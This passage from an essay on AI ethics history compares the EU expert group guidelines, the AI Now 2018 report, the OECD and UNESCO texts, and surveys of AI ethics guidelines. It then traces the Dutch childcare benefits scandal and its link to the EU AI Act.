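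Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The draft had a section on long-term risks, including conscious machines and AI that improves itself until people can no longer control it, but only a footnote remains in the final version. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics, had threatened to leave if the section stayed. This fits Smuha's observation that members often did not divide by the kind of organisation they represented on the most controversial points.

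Smuha argues that the consensus rule stopped any one group from imposing its views. It did, but it also made it hard to keep a prohibition that a large group of members opposed. The rules provided for a vote if consensus failed, and industry had half the seats. The procedure therefore favoured a weaker text even if every member acted in good faith.

Her main reply is that the guidelines were never meant to replace law. The Commission had asked for a non-binding document, and expert groups have no power to make binding rules. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations, in which it urged the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. It also urged the EU to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

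Legislation came more slowly than some members wanted. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, which bans some forms of social scoring and turns several of the seven requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems.

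Smuha was therefore right that the guidelines could prepare the ground for law, at least in that they did not prevent it. Metzinger's claim about delay also has some support. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. The recommendations appeared in June 2019, so the interruption delayed them by about seven months at most. It is harder to establish whether the industry members wanted the delay, because the evidence comes mainly from members who disagreed with them.

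### Which harms the reports cite

In the same month as the European draft, the AI Now Institute at New York University published its annual report. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) starts with what had gone wrong that year. Its introduction covers Cambridge Analytica, accusations that Facebook had incited ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, Project Maven and deaths caused by self-driving cars. It also describes how US immigration authorities altered a risk assessment program to recommend detention for everyone.

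One of their most detailed cases concerns Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a new program that allotted her 32 hours, and nobody explained why. Hundreds of other disabled people lost care in the same way. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and a court ruled the system erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then many people had gone without care they needed.

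Several of the report's ten recommendations correspond closely to particular incidents.

| Incident | Recommendation it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Police used Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs in an ACLU test | Strict regulation of face recognition |
| Houston's school district used a program in deciding which teachers to dismiss, though no employee could explain its results and the vendor resisted giving access | Companies that sell such systems to governments should waive trade secrecy |
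| Staff at Google, Amazon and Microsoft protested against military or immigration contracts | Protection for whistleblowers and for employees who refuse such work |
| Leaked documents showed IBM's Watson recommending "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments | Truth-in-advertising rules for AI products |
| Arkansas cut disabled people's home care | More money for lawsuits and for public advocates |

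The first chapter of the European expert group's draft, which sets out its rights, principles and critical concerns, warns about discrimination, manipulation and surveillance in general terms but names no incident in which an AI system harmed someone. In the next chapter, the group explains accountability with an imagined system that misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to pay. Klöver and Fanta praise the final version for its many examples, but those they mention are types of use, such as predictive policing and face recognition, rather than events.

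Revelations clearly shaped the American report and left little visible trace in the European one. But the two reports had different purposes, since AI Now wanted to show that specific institutions had failed, while the expert group was writing guidance for every organisation that uses AI. The group also had members from Google and IBM, two of the companies AI Now criticised, so a text that named them would have been harder to adopt by consensus. Company ties alone do not explain the difference, because Whittaker also worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft. Revelations could still have influenced the European report indirectly, for example through the research on bias that followed the COMPAS dispute.

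At least one of AI Now's demands predated the year's scandals. In October 2017 the AI Now Institute (2017) had called for core public institutions, such as criminal justice, to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. The Houston and Arkansas cases gave a stronger basis to this demand, which was at least a year old. Participants in the 2014 Montreal workshop had wanted stories of harm for the same reason.

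A report that relies on incidents also needs to describe them correctly. Whittaker and colleagues give Rekognition's error rate in the ACLU test as nearly 40 percent for non-white members of Congress and 5 percent for white members. But the ACLU reported that people of colour made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches, though they held only about 20 percent of the seats. The test did show bias, but much less than Whittaker and colleagues' figures suggest.

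Another limitation of relying on public incidents is that someone has to notice them. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's policy director, said in MuckRock's *AI Now report urges government, industry, and public work together* that when governments ended contracts for such systems, it was usually because of "some PR nightmare" or because a trial period had run out, and that they seldom studied the results unless a grant required it. If she is right, a harmful system that attracts no publicity can stay in use for years, and a reform agenda based on scandals will not address it.

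### The OECD principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Its 36 members signed them, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The following month the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

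The OECD's five principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent, is secure, and has someone accountable for it. They resemble the European guidelines partly because several members of the European group, and the Commission itself, also sat on the OECD's expert group. The OECD added five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding and worker training. Smuha criticises the principles as relatively abstract, because they leave out what following them would involve in practice.

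To follow up on its AI principles, the OECD opened an online observatory of national AI policies in 2020 and later began compiling an official database of AI incidents from news reports of harm. In 2024 it revised the principles, partly in response to generative AI, and added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than the principles, because EU lawmakers adopted it almost word for word in the AI Act.

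The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. Its foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The resulting convention opened for signature in September 2024 and binds only the states that ratify it.

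UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reached far more countries with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 but has given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

The Recommendation goes beyond the OECD's text by asking governments to act in eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, education and the environment. UNESCO also developed two tools to put the Recommendation into practice. Governments use the first to examine whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI, and public bodies use the second to assess a particular system's likely effects before buying or using it.

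The Recommendation also states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is the kind of red line Metzinger had wanted. China adopted the Recommendation with the other members, although three years earlier Whittaker and colleagues had described pervasive surveillance of the Uighur minority there. UNESCO asks states to report on their progress every four years, but it cannot punish a government that ignores the text.

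## Counting the guidelines: the survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena and its successors

The official reports were a small part of what organisations published in these years. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard University recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles every other day. She noticed that some vocabulary recurred but could not tell how similar the documents were, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Several research groups began collecting the documents to find out.

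Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), at ETH Zurich, compared 84 AI ethics guidelines, which was for several years the largest systematic collection. They found that companies, governments and campaigners were increasingly naming the same few principles but disagreed about what those principles require.

### How the survey found its documents

Companies and ministries put guidelines on their own websites, so no library database lists them. Jobin and colleagues therefore did a scoping review, which maps what exists on a broad subject, and adapted their search rules from a standard procedure for reviews in medicine.

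Jobin, Ienca and Vayena searched in three stages. They began with four web pages that already listed AI policy documents, which gave them 27 documents after removing duplicates. Next they typed six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", into Google, using private browsing so their search histories would not affect the results. The first 30 results for each phrase led to 13 more documents, and the next 170 led to another 15. They then followed the references in the documents they had, which added 17. They kept watching for new publications until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more. The cut-off was just late enough to include the final guidelines of the European expert group.

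To qualify for the survey, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related technology in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers left out academic papers and laws because they were studying soft law, meaning norms that an organisation issues but no court or regulator enforces.

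One researcher then read all the documents and labelled each relevant passage, producing 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 13 categories, then merged some to leave 11. Labelling by hand is more reliable than searching for keywords, since a company can ask for "explainability" without ever using the word "transparency". But it requires judgement about which labels belong together. The category for justice, for instance, covers discrimination, the right to appeal and access to the benefits of AI.

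Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. Including industry alliances brings the total for business to 23, and including intergovernmental organisations brings the total for public bodies to 26. The rest came mostly from universities, non-profit organisations and professional societies, along with one federation of trade unions and one political party.

In the published count, 21 documents came from the United States, 13 from Britain, 19 from EU institutions and other member states, and four from Japan. (The preprint gives 20 and 14 for the first two because it lists one American foundation as British.) Eight more countries had one document each. African and South American countries had none of their own and were represented only through international organisations.

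The sample contains fewer independent sources than documents. The AI Now Institute appears three times, with its reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018, and IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the engineering society IEEE appear twice each. Some issuers also borrowed from others in the sample. The European expert group, for example, took the principles in its draft from AI4People, which had drawn on the European Group on Ethics. Similar principles in such documents are partly evidence of copying.

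### Eleven principles

The following year Ienca and Vayena (2020) updated the survey for the Council of Europe. *AI Ethics Guidelines* covered 116 documents and used the same eleven categories. The table shows how many documents in each survey mentioned each principle.

| Principle | Examples of what the category covers | 2019 survey (84 documents) | 2020 update (116 documents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
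| Transparency | explainability, disclosure, communication | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | safety, security, prevention | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | accountability, liability, integrity | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | personal or private information | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
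| Beneficence (doing good) | well-being, peace, the common good | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | consent, choice, self-determination | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | trustworthiness | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | environment, energy | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Dignity | dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | social security, cohesion | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

No principle appears in every document, but the first five appear in more than half. The close match between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Ienca and Vayena started from four existing lists, including their own from 2019.

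Sustainability and solidarity were near the bottom of the table. Jobin and colleagues thought the neglect of sustainability was a particular problem because AI uses so much energy, and they found that guidelines mentioned solidarity mainly in connection with lost jobs. Less than two years later, "Stochastic Parrots" made the energy argument prominent, so the list of common principles in 2019 was a poor guide to what researchers would soon debate.

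### One word, several demands

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each of the eleven principles means, why it matters, what or whom it applies to, and how to put it into practice. The documents differed in all four ways on transparency, the most popular principle.

Some issuers of guidelines want developers to publish source code. Others want them to explain individual decisions in non-technical language, disclose what data they use and why, admit a system's limitations, or state who is responsible for it. A few want to know how much money an organisation has invested in AI. Ienca and Vayena later sorted these demands into those about making algorithms understandable and those about making the people who build and use them more open.

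The reasons given for transparency vary just as much. Most issuers present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some value it because the law requires it or because it wins customers' trust, and a few connect it with democracy. To achieve it, companies mostly propose technical tools that explain a model's output, while data protection authorities and non-profit organisations prefer audits. Issuers that all endorse transparency can therefore want different measures.

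Two of these demands were met in the *Loomis* case. Eric Loomis knew that his judge had seen a COMPAS score, and the report containing it stated limits on its use. But he could not see the formula, and even the formula would not have revealed the racial gap in false positives that ProPublica found. A guideline that calls only for "transparency" does not specify which of these things a defendant should get.

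Definitions differ even among companies. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues quote two of them in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), a later and larger survey. The Chinese company Tencent promises to explain decisions "when appropriate". The consultancy PwC wants AI systems to reveal the reasoning behind each decision, with explanations suited to regulators, data scientists, managers and customers.

The other common principles are no more precise. Few documents define responsibility, and those that assign it name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Jobin and colleagues found disagreement even over whether an AI system should itself be held accountable, much as a person is. Companies mention discrimination much less often than bias or fairness, and they tend to favour technical fixes, whereas other issuers want a right to appeal. On privacy, Corrêa and colleagues cite a contrast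 that Fjeld's team had noticed. A Chinese white paper of 2018 accepts that AI may obtain more information about people than they agreed to give, while an Indian government paper says citizens should learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent.

Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied data sets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data. IBM had already faced this problem with the Flickr photographs it collected after *Gender Shades*. Issuers also disagree about harm. Some say AI must never cause it, while others, like Google in 2018, accept some harm if the benefits are large enough. Few people can object to a list that includes both fairness and privacy, because it leaves open which takes priority when they conflict.

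This vagueness can be defended with the idea of a "norm cluster", which *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), the most recent survey, borrows from the political scientist Carla Winston. On this view, an international norm is a loose bundle of problems, values and behaviours, and states that adopt it combine the parts in different ways that the others accept as close enough. We should therefore expect both convergence and divergence when a norm spreads. Constitutions also contain broad words such as "liberty", and people who disagree about what these words mean can still live under the same text.

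Courts decide what a constitutional term such as "liberty" means in a particular case, and their decisions bind the losing side. Voluntary guidelines have no equivalent, so a company that publishes them can usually decide for itself what they mean until lawmakers make them binding. Agreement on vocabulary may help lawmakers do that, as it did when the EU turned several of the expert group's requirements into legal duties.

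### Smaller and larger surveys

Other researchers chose their documents differently. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist, picked 22 guidelines that he considered important in the international debate, excluding any more than five years old. (Corrêa and colleagues count 21, but the percentages they quote fit 22, the figure also given in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*.) *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and her colleagues, covered 36 documents from many kinds of institution, including some from Latin America. The table compares the share of documents that included each principle in these two surveys and in the survey of 84.

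| Principle | Hagendorff's 22 documents | Fjeld's 36 documents | Jobin's 84 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 68% | 94% | 87% |
| Justice or fairness | 77% | 100% | 81% |
| Privacy | 77% | 97% | 56% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 77% | 97% | 71% |

All three surveys find the same four principles in most documents, so it is fairly certain that the documents converge on the same words. The exact figures and the ranking are much less certain, since transparency comes first in one survey and last of the four in the other two, and the share for privacy ranges from 56 to 97 percent. Part of the difference must come from which documents each survey included. A long report from a large organisation can cover every principle, while a company's half-page statement may list only three or four, so a survey that concentrates on major documents will tend to find higher percentages.

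Hagendorff focused more on what the guidelines left out. He found little about military AI, disinformation, lost jobs, workers' rights or the long-term risks of more advanced AI. Only eight of the 22 guidelines he reviewed dealt with educating the public about AI, and four with certifying AI products. He suggested that the most common principles were those that engineers can most easily express in mathematics and address with technical tools. The history of fairness metrics after COMPAS supports this explanation. But it explains less well why he found accountability, which depends mostly on institutions, as often as fairness and privacy.

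Corrêa and colleagues objected to choosing documents by prominence, since a description of worldwide opinion should include the less famous ones. They collected theirs from two public inventories, of 167 and 90 documents, and from their own web searches. After removing duplicates, they had 200 documents from 37 countries, written in or translated into English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. A team member coded each document, and one person then reviewed all the coding.

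They identified 17 principles, and the five most common were transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and a group they called reliability, which includes safety and trustworthiness. The list is familiar partly because the team started with principles from earlier surveys, including the one by Jobin and colleagues, and adjusted the list as they read. They could have found that an old principle had become rare, but they were less likely to notice a concern that was missing from the earlier surveys.

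The larger sample let them compare kinds of issuer. Governments most often called for transparency (89.5 percent of their documents), companies most often promised reliability (87.5 percent), and civil society groups most often demanded fairness (88.2 percent). According to *Ethics Without Teeth?*, Schiff and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 112 documents. Companies concentrated on technical problems such as bias, public bodies on unemployment and economic growth, and non-governmental organisations on a wider range of issues, including accountability and misinformation. These differences suggest that each kind of organisation prioritised principles that suited its own position. A company can keep a promise of reliability by improving its product, but a promise of fairness may require it to compensate somebody.

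Corrêa and colleagues also found that only 2 percent of the documents included practical tools for applying the principles, and that 98 percent were soft law. Two thirds did not name their authors, even though transparency was the most frequently cited principle across the documents.

Corrêa and colleagues also call the earlier surveys irreproducible because nobody had released the data. This is too harsh on the survey of 84 documents, since its supplementary table lists each document's issuer, date, audience and search route. For example, DeepMind's principles of October 2017 were found only through another document's references, and guidance from Norway's data protection authority was beyond the first 30 search results. Anyone can check those entries, but checking the counts of principles would mean coding the documents again.

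### Missing countries

Jobin and colleagues warned that rich countries were shaping the debate and that it might neglect local knowledge and global fairness. They acknowledged that their choice of languages may have skewed the sample. They did not search in Spanish or Portuguese, which could explain the absence of South America. The choice of languages explains the absence of Africa less well, because English and French are official languages in much of the continent.

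Later surveys narrowed the gap a little. Ienca and Vayena added Spanish and Dutch and found documents from China, Russia and Mexico, but still none from a South American or African country. Corrêa and colleagues, who could read Portuguese, found seven from Latin America, three of them Brazilian. They found one from Africa, but a survey of guidelines misses countries that deal with the same problems through ordinary law. Corrêa and colleagues noted that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on privacy and data protection and that Mauritius had published an AI strategy.

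China published 102,161 papers on AI in 2019 and the United States published 74,386, yet Corrêa and colleagues found only 11 Chinese documents, compared with 58 American ones. None of these teams searched in Chinese, so their counts for China include few untranslated documents.

The imbalance also appears within a single industry. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* found eight guidelines for AI in health care, two from intergovernmental organisations and six from high-income countries.

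European documents also have readers outside Europe. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 papers that referred to some guideline. Forty of them cited the European expert group, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, and 21 cited the Chinese government's principles for responsible AI.

By the 2020s African and South American governments were publishing their own documents. *Ethics Without Teeth?* covers 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and nine from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G7. They include national plans or strategies from Argentina, Chile, Brazil, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, and the African Union's 2024 strategy. Nearly all of these appeared after Jobin and colleagues had stopped searching, so the blank areas on their map were partly due to a lack of documents,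 not just a failure to find them.

The abstract of the 2026 survey reports "universal adoption", at 100 percent, of fairness, privacy and two other principles. This means that each principle appeared in more than half of the declarations in each of four regions. In the Americas, for example, between 63 and 75 percent of declarations included privacy. The abstract counts accountability among the universal principles, but the discussion section puts it at 75 percent. One person did all the coding. The appendix has 42 entries instead of 54, and some entries combine several documents.

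Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 17 percent of their documents, while *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports environmental sustainability in 75 percent of European declarations, more than 75 percent of African ones and all of the Asian ones. The two sets of figures do not measure the same thing, because the 2026 survey merged terms such as "do no harm" and "beneficence" into its categories for social and environmental well-being. Governments may well also care more about AI's energy use than they did in 2019.

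*Ethics Without Teeth?* distinguishes three levels of enforceability, and most of the 54 declarations belong to the lowest. They list values, but no law, oversight body or duty to report backs them. More countries now help write principles, but most of what they have added is also soft law.

### Do the counts support the origin story?

Jobin and colleagues found that 88 percent of the documents they surveyed appeared after 2016. (*Ethics Without Teeth?* misreports this as an increase of 88 percent.) The timing fits the usual story of how ethical AI began, since "Machine Bias" came out in May 2016 and many of the best-known scandals followed within two years.

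Ten of the 84 documents date from 2016 or earlier. Four are from 2015 or earlier, too early to be responses to the COMPAS investigation: principles of robotics from a British research council (2011), a French report on the ethics of robotics research (2014), the ethics policy of an Icelandic research institute (2015) and an American framework for big data (2015). As their subjects suggest, organisations wrote about robots and big data before "AI" became the usual label, and a Google search for "AI principles" favours documents that use the newer term. The ACM's guidelines of 1966 would not qualify. The surge after 2016 was real, but the search method probably inflated the 88 percent figure and made the surge look more sudden than it was.

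Jobin and colleagues suggest that the surge can be seen as a response to AI research, whose output and market had grown drastically. They do not attribute it to scandals. In their introduction, they also say that governments and international organisations were responding to fears about lost jobs, malicious use, unaccountable systems and bias, which had been prominent in the press and in scientific writing. Revelations had contributed to some of these fears, particularly about bias, but the fear of mass unemployment was based on a prediction. Jobin and colleagues do not test these explanations against each other.

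Growth in AI research alone does not easily explain when the guidelines appeared. In both of the larger surveys, publication peaked in 2018. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, 61 appeared that year. Ienca and Vayena found a clear fall in 2019, although AI research did not shrink that year. Perhaps most large organisations that wanted principles already had them by then. Ienca and Vayena, who searched in February 2020, may also have missed some recent documents that other websites had not yet listed.

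Corrêa and colleagues are more sympathetic to the origin story. They think the growth of the AI industry caused the "AI ethics boom", but add that particular events may have helped, and name COMPAS, Cambridge Analytica, the first death caused by a self-driving Uber car and Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. They also mention increased research funding. They do not trace any document to a particular event.

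The survey's data count somewhat against a simple link between each scandal and a matching principle. Fairness was already among the leading principles in 2014, before the COMPAS scandal of 2016, and accountability, not fairness, led in 2017. Transparency led in 2018, although a simple link would predict that Cambridge Analytica would put privacy first that year. This is not strong evidence, because very few documents date from 2014, and because a secret risk score is a reason to demand accountability and transparency as well as fairness.

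Sixty documents mention avoiding harm, while 41 mention doing good. Jobin and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects negativity bias, the general human tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones. In the published version of their article, they add that issuers may have wanted to keep developers in check. Another possible explanation is that the people writing the documents had just read about wrongful arrests or biased scores.

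Neither the survey nor its successors can separate these explanations, and there are others. Medical ethics, from which AI4People took most of its principles, has its own tradition of putting the avoidance of harm first. The category of avoiding harm is also broad, since it includes documents that cover only security against hackers. The European expert group dropped the duty to do good only after a dispute, so in that case the emphasis on harm was negotiated and not just an unconscious bias.

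The harms that issuers had in mind are closer to the scandals. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or physical injury. "Machine Bias" and *Gender Shades* were about discrimination, and the Cambridge Analytica reports were about privacy. But computer ethics had dealt with both for decades, so someone writing guidelines in 2018 did not need a recent scandal to think of either.

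A more direct test would count how many documents cite a particular incident and check whether they did so before or after it became famous. None of these surveys recorded this. They show which words organisations chose and roughly when, but not why. An organisation that wrote "fairness" in 2018 may have been reacting to ProPublica, copying a competitor or preparing for regulation.

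## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the move from principles to law

Motives are easier to trace in the Dutch case than in voluntary guidelines, because Dutch ministers, judges and members of parliament had to explain themselves in public. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Software did only part of the damage, though many people call the affair an AI scandal.

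### How the tax authority selected parents

Dutch parents who work or study can get back part of what they pay for daycare, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for the poorest. The state pays in advance and settles the account afterwards, so the system is open to both honest mistakes and fraud. The tax authority focused more on fraud from 2011. Political pressure grew when it emerged that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

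In 2013 the tax authority introduced its risk classification model. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It then gave each new application points on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare, and added them up to give a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications to review by hand. They could not see why the model had picked a particular parent.

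One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough on its own to make it high. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the regulator confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Nationality can affect entitlement, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and the regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had dropped the nationality indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

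The regulator found that second nationality was not among the model's inputs, though many accounts, including one by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, list it as one. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second passport simply as Dutch. Officials did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, and they used nationality in separate investigations of organised fraud.

A high score led to a review, during which officials could withhold payment and ask the parent for documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest error.

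### All or nothing

The size of the repayments ruined families. The tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit if a parent had forgotten a signature or underpaid her share of the daycare bill.

Suppose a year of daycare costs €15,000. The state pays €13,500, and the parent owes the other €1,500 but pays only €1,200. Together they have paid 98 percent of the bill, so a proportionate rule would have the state reclaim 2 percent of the benefit, or €270. The state reclaimed the full €13,500 under the all-or-nothing rule.

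A second rule made this worse. If a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed, without checking, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her pay in instalments. Poorer parents had received larger benefits and so owed more. Amnesty International describes parents who lost their homes, their jobs or their marriages. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

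### Victims, inquiries and fines

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, put the total at more than €1.7 billion.

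The number of victims is now in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. The state had compensated them because it assumed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without a warning letter, although the authority's records listed such letters. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, at most about 24,000 of the parents recognised so far were victims.

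The compensation process continues for people with larger losses. The foundation that handles most claims for extra damages completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). A court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling on 3 December 2026.

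Officials had plenty of warning, including the National Ombudsman's criticism in August 2017 of the harsh treatment of 232 families. A month earlier, the tax authority had told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for checks, a statement it withdrew only in April 2019. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to national attention in 2018.

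In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. His party won, and he stayed on as prime minister. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a second inquiry called those in power "blind to people, blind to justice" and warned that the same thing could happen again.

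The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality. It imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022). The list held 270,000 names, including those of some children (DutchNews, 2021). Because one part of the state was paying another, the fines mattered mainly as official findings that the conduct had been illegal.

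### How far the algorithm was to blame

The model discriminated by design, since nationality was one of its inputs. The wider system also had unequal effects. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the tax authority selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent. Households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3 percent of the 1,000 highest risk scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. This figure is hard to interpret without the share of all applicants who had such incomes.

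But the model probably selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 9,000 for review between 2013 and July 2020, when the tax authority stopped using it. The number may be higher, because the tax authority also said it reviewed nearly every application with a score above 0.8. Some victims had lost their benefits before the model existed. Others, including the 232 families in the ombudsman's report, came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency. Officials did not need a risk score for each parent to start those investigations.

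Legislation, officials and judges determined what happened to parents after the model selected them for review. Parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud. The tax authority read the benefits law as requiring full repayment even for small errors, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. If repayment had been proportionate, many parents selected by the same model would have faced a delay and a small bill. A perfectly fair model would have selected fewer foreign parents, but small errors would still have ruined those it did select, because they would have had to repay everything.

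Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, which is a more limited claim than some of its readers make. It attributes the scandal as a whole to harsh rules, unjustified accusations and officials who ignored warnings. But the model made those failures harder to detect. Neither a parent nor the official reviewing her file could find out that nationality had raised her score, so the parent could not complain about it.

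### SyRI and two scandals abroad

A Dutch court had by then stopped a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI let public bodies combine their data on taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag people for fraud investigations, and authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI chose people and that the law had too few safeguards. The government did not appeal.

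The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused anyone, and they won before most people abroad had heard of the benefits scandal. An objection to the secrecy of COMPAS scores had failed in *Loomis*, but the objection to secrecy succeeded in The Hague, partly because the European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to justify an intrusion into private life.

Governments elsewhere made comparable mistakes with much simpler calculations. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged welfare recipients' yearly income over two-week periods and unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people whose real earnings had varied. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a formula that lowered almost 40 percent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. It withdrew the results within days, after pupils protested.

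### From the scandal to a register

In January 2021, during the debate on *Unprecedented Injustice*, Dutch members of parliament asked the government to set up a public register of the algorithms it uses. Amnesty International made the same demand that October and also called for compulsory human rights impact assessments and a ban on using nationality to score people for fraud risk. The national register opened in December 2022. The records connect it directly to the scandal, although Amsterdam and Helsinki had already opened their own registers in September 2020.

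An algorithm register lets journalists and lawyers ask about a system before it is known to have harmed anyone. But publication was voluntary at first, so agencies could leave out systems they wanted to hide. An entry for the risk classification model could also have disclosed that it used nationality without showing how much money a parent could lose over a missing signature.

### What the AI Act owes to the scandals

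The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits a few, such as social scoring, some uses of biometrics, and predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. None of these prohibitions would clearly have covered the Dutch model, which picked out applications likely to contain errors and passed them to officials.

The Act's high-risk category fits much better. It includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that grade students. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must register their use of most such systems in an EU database.

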